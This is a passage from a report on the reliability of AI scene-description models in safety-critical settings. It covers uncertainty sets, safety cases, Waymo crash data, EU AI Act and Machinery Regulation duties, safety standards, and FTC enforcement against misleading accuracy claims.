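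Their method first adjusts the scores so that the prediction sets grow when the model does not clearly favour one action. For each calibration route, it then takes the worst score that the right action received at any step, and it uses these worst scores to set the threshold by the standard conformal procedure. If new routes are exchangeable with the calibration routes, the sets contain the right action at every step of a route with at least the target probability. Over 300 random splits of the data, average coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

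The price is larger sets. For a navigation model called DUET, the average set grew from 2.6 to 6.7 actions at the 90 percent level. Feliren and colleagues then let DUET ask for help when its set exceeded a certain size, and a simulated helper supplied the right action:

| When DUET asks | How often it asks | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 possible actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
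| More than 8 possible actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 possible action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The simulated helper knew the whole building and never made a mistake. The success rates would probably be lower with a real helper, who would make mistakes, as people who review alarms do. Feliren and colleagues also chose the set sizes after seeing the test results. They point out that the guarantee doesn't cover routes on which someone has intervened, because help changes what the robot encounters next.

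In buildings that the models had not seen in training, the sets still contained the right action at more than 90 percent of individual steps, meeting the 90 percent target, but the guarantee for whole routes failed in five of the six combinations of model and dataset that the researchers checked. A deployer would have the same problem after moving the roadworks vehicle to another city.

Time is the main obstacle to asking for help on the road. At one description a second, even the lowest ask rate in the table above would mean about four questions a minute. If a remote operator takes ten seconds to answer, a vehicle travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 112 metres. It has to slow down or stop before it sends a question, so asking for help depends on having a safe fallback. The vehicle also sends questions only when the model is uncertain, so it won't send one about a kneeling worker if the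 model assigns almost no probability to his being there.

### Putting the argument in writing

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the broader term "assurance case", divide it into claims about the system or its surroundings, evidence that supports the most basic claims, and an argument that explains how those claims together establish the main one.

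Engineers start by listing hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm. They change the design to remove or reduce each hazard, then look for new hazards the changes introduced. For example, a sprinkler reduces the danger of fire, but it can fail or go off by accident. This process produces a set of requirements. The engineers must then show that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that any extra parts do no harm.

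For the roadworks vehicle, the main claim could be that it dangerously misses a worker no more than once in ten million hours. Given one worker an hour, it might rest on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle drives only by day, on listed streets, at up to 25 miles per hour | Tests of the controls that enforce these limits | A routing error |
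| The description omits at most 1 worker in 1,000 | 3,000 independent encounters with no omission | New clothing or a new version of the model |
| The second sensor misses at most 1 in 10,000 of the workers the description omits | 30,000 omissions, all caught by the sensor | A barrel or a power fault that affects both |
| The vehicle stops in time if either one reports a worker | Braking tests and a proof about the control program | Worn brakes or a wet road |

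Writing the argument out as separate claims shows where more accuracy would help and where it wouldn't. An ordinary test can check the second claim. Testing the third would take 30 million encounters, so the deployer has to find a different kind of evidence or change the design. Confidence in the whole argument also falls as the number of claims grows. If the deployer is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 percent.

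Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to attack such a case before anyone relies on it, and want it strong enough that no plausible new information would overturn it. The column of possible defeaters lists some objections to start with. A critic might add that a description can mention a worker but place him on the wrong side of the barrier, an error that none of the four claims covers.

Understanding how a part works can provide a different kind of evidence, which gives conservative Bayesian inference a well-founded starting belief. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if engineers analyse a conventional emergency brake and are 95 percent confident that its software contains no dangerous faults, a period of failure-free testing supports confidence in a period of use ten times as long. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in a vision-language model, so a safety case can be much stronger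 if it depends on a conventional backup instead of the description, provided that the backup actually deals with the hazard.

### Is it enough to beat human drivers?

Many people would say that a standard of one failure in ten million hours is too strict. Human drivers also fail to see workers, and about 35,000 people die on US roads each year. If machines caused a tenth as many deaths, replacing every human driver would save about 31,500 lives a year. On this view, a regulator who waits for machines to meet the standard while people keep driving is choosing the more dangerous option.

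The best evidence comes from Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rates of the company's driverless taxis, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, with those of human drivers, matched by place, road type and vehicle type. It appears to be the latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crash rates. The taxis had 79 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96 percent (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

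Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, that have not been through peer review. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
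| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Researchers outside the company have reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurers' institute IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This matters because companies have had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results by city, ranging from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco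 had 35 percent fewer.

Some critics object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of modern automatic brakes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance study over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which partly answers this objection.

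The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven slightly less than that, and in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. A comparison of totals counts a death like that against the taxi, whoever was at fault.

Waymo's crash record can't be credited to scene descriptions, because its cars combine several kinds of sensor and work within a restricted domain. The record is evidence for the whole design. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied. Waymo presents its crash data as a check after the fact and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated.

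Beating human drivers is also a demanding standard. They have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, which at 25 miles per hour is roughly one in four million hours of driving. The 10⁻⁷ target for the roadworks vehicle is only about two and a half times stricter. If the vehicle relies on a description that omits 5 percent of workers, and one omitted worker in 1,000 is in its path, it would hit someone about every 20,000 hours. Most people survive a collision at that speed, but these collisions would be about 200 times as frequent as human drivers' fatal accidents, so the vehicle would probably fail the human standard as well.

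### Who bears the remaining errors?

Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, five of them roadworkers. Driverless vehicles replace them and injure 20 people a year, ten of them roadworkers. Injuries have fallen by 80 percent, but the risk to roadworkers has doubled. Everyone else benefits, but the roadworkers didn't choose the vehicles and may never ride in one.

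A reasonable compromise is to require that the machines reduce total injuries without increasing them for any identifiable group. A supporter of the average could object that 85 fewer injuries among other people outweigh five more among workers, and that human driving already distributes harm unfairly. That would justify the machines if there were no way to protect the workers as well, but there usually is, such as keeping the vehicles away from roadworks until they perform better there.

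Waymo's results partly meet that condition, since no type of crash became significantly more common. But the results are broken down by type of crash, not by group of people. "Pedestrian" includes children, roadworkers and adults in ordinary clothes, and seven injury crashes are too few to divide among them. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

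Machine errors are also distributed differently from human ones. If one driver is too tired to notice a worker in reflective strips, the next is probably awake. Waymo runs nearly 4,000 cars, and if their software had such a weakness, every car with that version would have it, so the same worker would face the failure repeatedly. But nobody can correct all tired drivers at once, while Waymo can correct or withdraw its whole fleet, as it did on the freeways.

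The public may not accept the average anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that a tenfold improvement is "nowhere near good enough" because even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. They think the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash each was enough to end the Uber and Cruise programmes. In the Cruise case, a human driver had hit the pedestrian first and thrown her into the driverless car's path. A deployer has to plan for this public reaction, even though it doesn't prove that the higher target is morally right.

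A lower rate per mile may not reduce a city's injuries either, if the number of miles grows. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while Waymo was expanding there. Robotaxis are too small a share of traffic for those totals to show whether they reduce injuries. The concern is that they will draw riders from buses and trains, which are safer still.

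For the roadworks vehicle, the most useful comparison would be the number of workers human drivers hit for every thousand they pass. Police reports and mileage figures can't provide it, because neither records the workers whom drivers passed safely. To count those workers, the deployer would have to film ordinary traffic at its own sites.

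## What do laws and standards require suppliers to show?

A supplier that reports 95 percent accuracy may have to explain the figure, depending on where it sells the model and what the buyer's machine does with the descriptions. For some uses in the European Union (EU), suppliers will have to declare how they measured accuracy and what reduces it. Safety standards call for a reasoned argument about the errors that remain. In the United States, regulators mostly act after a company makes a claim it can't support. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for a scene-description model.

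### When is a description model "high-risk"?

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a *third-party conformity assessment*, a check by an outside body. A system is also normally high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components in road traffic management and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Software that describes building sites to record who isn't wearing a helmet would probably be high-risk.

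*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a model "driver assistance" if a machine uses it to detect workers.

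A security camera that calls guards whenever a description mentions someone holding a baseball bat could fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a false description could get a child hurt. Annex III has no separate category for weapon detection, and the camera doesn't meet the second condition for regulated products if it needs an outside assessment only because of radio interference. Borderline cases like this may become clearer when the Commission finishes its guidelines on classification, which were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

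### One model, three sets of rules

The same model could do three jobs at the roadworks. It could turn a traffic signal red when a worker steps into the open lane, stop a truck-mounted robot arm that places cones when someone comes within reach, or tell a driverless vehicle what is ahead. Different EU rules apply to each job:

| Use of the description | Main EU rules | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
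| Turning the signal red | AI Act, including its duties on accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
| Stopping the robot arm | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| Driving the vehicle | Vehicle approval rules | Already in force, with no fixed date for adding AI requirements |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI will apply later than legislators first planned. The rules for uses in Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. For regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the Omnibus moved the date to 2 August 2028. The EU says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

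A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it makes a significant change to the design. Public authorities often run traffic signals, and systems for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. It isn't clear whether retraining the model would count as a significant change, although it can alter every description the model produces.

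### A learned component in a machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers machinery mounted on motor vehicles, such as the cone-placing arm, but not ordinary motor vehicles themselves. It defines a safety function as a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Stopping the arm when someone is within reach fits that definition. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, which IBF Solutions lists as a correction to the original text.

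Some machinery needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six such categories, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation never defines "self-evolving". The term could cover any model that adjusted itself during training, or only models that keep learning after sale. The narrower reading would exclude most suppliers' models from this category, because most suppliers freeze their models before selling them.

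Whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving also affects whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. If it does count, the arm needs an outside assessment, which makes the model high-risk under the Act. Otherwise, the model is high-risk only if the arm needs an outside assessment for another reason. The classification doesn't change how likely the arm is to hit a worker whom the description omits.

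Until the Omnibus, AI in high-risk machinery was due to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers will now deal mainly with the Machinery Regulation and, in principle, will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on accuracy, data, human oversight and incident reports.

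The AI Act's requirements will affect driverless vehicles only when the Commission takes them into account in new vehicle rules. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles already mention an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This criterion covers the whole vehicle, so the manufacturer still has to decide how much of that risk can come from wrong scene descriptions.

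### Declaring accuracy and what lowers it

The AI Act's accuracy rules will apply directly to the traffic signal. *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't give a figure or prescribe a metric, and only calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

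A supplier could therefore choose to count correct claims, real objects or error-free descriptions, but the deployer would at least know which the figure measured. The Act also requires suppliers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A 95 percent threshold might suit a photo archive but would be hard to justify for a signal that protects workers.

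A single figure isn't enough for the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what else they must contain, including:

- the accuracy that the deployer can expect, and any "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect it
- any "known or foreseeable" circumstance in which intended use or predictable misuse may lead to risks to health and safety
- when appropriate, performance for specific people or groups on whom the supplier intends the system to be used
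- when appropriate, relevant information about the training and test data
- measures for human oversight, and any changes to the system that the supplier planned in advance

The difference between "and" and "or" in the first two items could matter. A supplier that has never tested its model on workers in reflective strips could argue that it doesn't know whether the strips reduce accuracy. But the braking tests on dummies in such clothing are public, so a careful supplier could foresee a problem, and the second item requires suppliers to disclose foreseeable safety risks even if they haven't confirmed them.

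The wording on groups is weaker. A supplier can argue that separate results aren't appropriate, or that the system isn't "used" on roadworkers who are only near it. The second argument is unconvincing for a signal meant to protect roadworkers. Still, the duty to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy more clearly covers a slice such as "people in reflective clothing at night", because that slice combines clothing and lighting.

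The recitals in the Act's introductory text also discourage selective figures. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, suppliers should explain performance in a way that is "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

### What the model's supplier owes the system's builder

The company that builds the signal may buy its description model from someone else. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, the two must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are *general-purpose AI models*, a category that includes many vision-language models.

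Under another part of Article 25, a company takes over the supplier's legal duties if it turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using photo-captioning software to control the signal. The original supplier must then provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. In 2026, the European Union added fines for breaking these rules.

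The original supplier can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a deployer should check the terms of use before building anything. The terms can exclude safety uses even if the supplier advertises 95 percent accuracy on its website.

Article 25 may not apply to the robot arm, because it isn't among the provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. Unless the Commission includes it anyway, the arm's manufacturer will have to obtain a list of failure modes by contract.

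### What the safety standards ask for

Technical standards describe the work needed to support a safety claim in more detail than laws do. They are usually voluntary, but a deployer can make compliance with one a condition of purchase.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers systems that cause harm without breaking down. It applies when a working camera's software can't recognise a worker in reflective strips, for example, but not when the camera has a loose cable. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and improve the design or restrict its use. They also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has listed yet. The manufacturer must set criteria for acceptable remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets them.

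ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. Engineers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data. For the roadworks vehicle, they might require accurately labelled training and test images that include kneeling workers and reflective clothing at night. They then have to argue, with evidence, that the model's remaining errors don't create an unreasonable risk, and keep checking this after release.

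UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centers on the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and mistakes for the manufacturer to consider. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For a claim that descriptions omit at most one worker in 1,000, the deployer would count omissions on the road and investigate if the rate were higher.

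None of these three standards sets a numerical pass mark for a learned component. IEC 61508 sets numerical failure rates, but for complete safety functions. A certificate of compliance with ISO/PAS 8800 would therefore be evidence of careful work, but the deployer would still need to see the targets the manufacturer chose.

There are good reasons not to set a common pass mark. A missed worker is more serious at the signal than in a photo archive, and suppliers would have an incentive to train for whichever metric the standard used. But without one, two manufacturers can follow the same standard and accept very different risks. A common format for reporting errors would avoid much of this problem without setting one number for every use.

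Work on AI in general functional safety is less advanced. In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety methods apply to them. Engineers can use existing standards for some technologies and need additional methods for others, while no adequate methods are known for the hardest cases. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them, and the committees were still drafting it in 2025.

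### False accuracy claims in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, so a supplier doesn't normally have to publish an accuracy figure. If it does, the Federal Trade Commission can take action when the figure is misleading or the supplier lacks evidence for it.

In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, whose scanners New York tested in its subway, of making false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about these abilities and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. In 2025 the FTC settled a case against Workado, which had advertised 98 percent accuracy for a program that detects AI-written text. The program's developers had trained it mainly to classify academic writing, and according to the FTC, independent tests found it was only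 53 percent accurate on general writing.

Neither product describes scenes, but the Workado case closely resembles the problem with a supplier's 95 percent accuracy figure. If the supplier measured accuracy on daytime streets but advertised the model for roadworks at night, the figure could be correct for the test and still mislead the buyer.

In a third case, which concerned images directly, the FTC alleged in December 2024 that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its facial-recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. The claim concerned performance across groups of people, so a supplier that promises equal accuracy for children and adults should expect to need evidence for both.

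This kind of enforcement can't replace a duty to disclose, because it begins after a company makes a claim. A supplier that publishes nothing about reflective clothing has made no claim for the FTC to test. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, but only if it makes the rest of the advertising misleading.

### The vest and the bat

The following table applies the AI Act's rules to a high-risk system such as the traffic signal. For the bat, it assumes that the security camera also counts as high-risk, which is doubtful.

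| What the deployer would want to know | Must the supplier disclose it? |
|---|---|
| What the 95 percent figure counts | Yes |
| That reflective strips make the model miss workers at night | Yes, if this risk is known or foreseeable |
| That the model may mistake a toothbrush for a bat | Yes, if the mistake could foreseeably lead to harm |
| How often it misses children | Only "when appropriate" |
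| What the test images showed | Only "when appropriate" |
| How often it omits workers, separately from other errors | No explicit duty |
| How many scenes the supplier tested in each condition | No explicit duty |
| The margin of error around each result | No explicit duty |
| How often claims with 90 percent confidence are right | No explicit duty |
| Whether it meets a legal limit on dangerous errors | No such limit exists |

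A supplier could meet its duty to warn about reflective strips by writing "accuracy may be lower for people in reflective clothing". That warning would be useful, but the deployer couldn't tell from it whether the model misses 2 percent of such workers or all of them. The supplier may have to keep more detailed test reports for the authorities, but the deployer has no general right to see them.

The deployer can ask for the missing numbers in its contract. For example, it could require the supplier to report how many night-time encounters with workers in reflective clothing it tested, and in how many the model omitted the worker. No omissions in 299 independent encounters would support a limit of 1 percent on the omission rate for that condition, which the overall accuracy figure can't do. The contract should also require new results before each update and allow the deployer to run its own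 tests. A small deployer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier, which is a reason to put at least some of them into law.

### Is current guidance good enough?

The National Academies report calls for new standards, regulations and test methods. Jonathan How, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who served on the committee, said at the October 2025 webinar that guidance had made a lot of progress, but that "these measures so far are inadequate to accomplish what's necessary for the future" (quoted in Frueh's article).

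The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards weren't ready. This supports part of How's criticism, although the postponement wasn't a reply to the committee. Manufacturers can reasonably object to a duty to be "appropriately" accurate when nobody has agreed how to measure it. For workers, the delay means suppliers can sell such systems for longer without making these disclosures.

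In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the US think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) accepts the Academies' diagnosis. He argues that organisations have had to adapt to unreliable models when developers should have made the models reliable. He recommends that the US government invest $1.5 billion over five years in *neuro-symbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, and create new ways to evaluate it for safety-critical use. Explicit rules could make the vehicle's decisions easier to check. They would help less with the scene description, because a rule such as "stop for a worker" works only if the system has recognised the worker.

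*How* also recommends that companies report near misses. The AI Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents, such as those that lead to death or serious harm to someone's health. If a model's description omits a worker and he jumps out of the way unhurt, the supplier generally does not have to report it, so other deployers of the same model may not learn of the failure until it injures someone.
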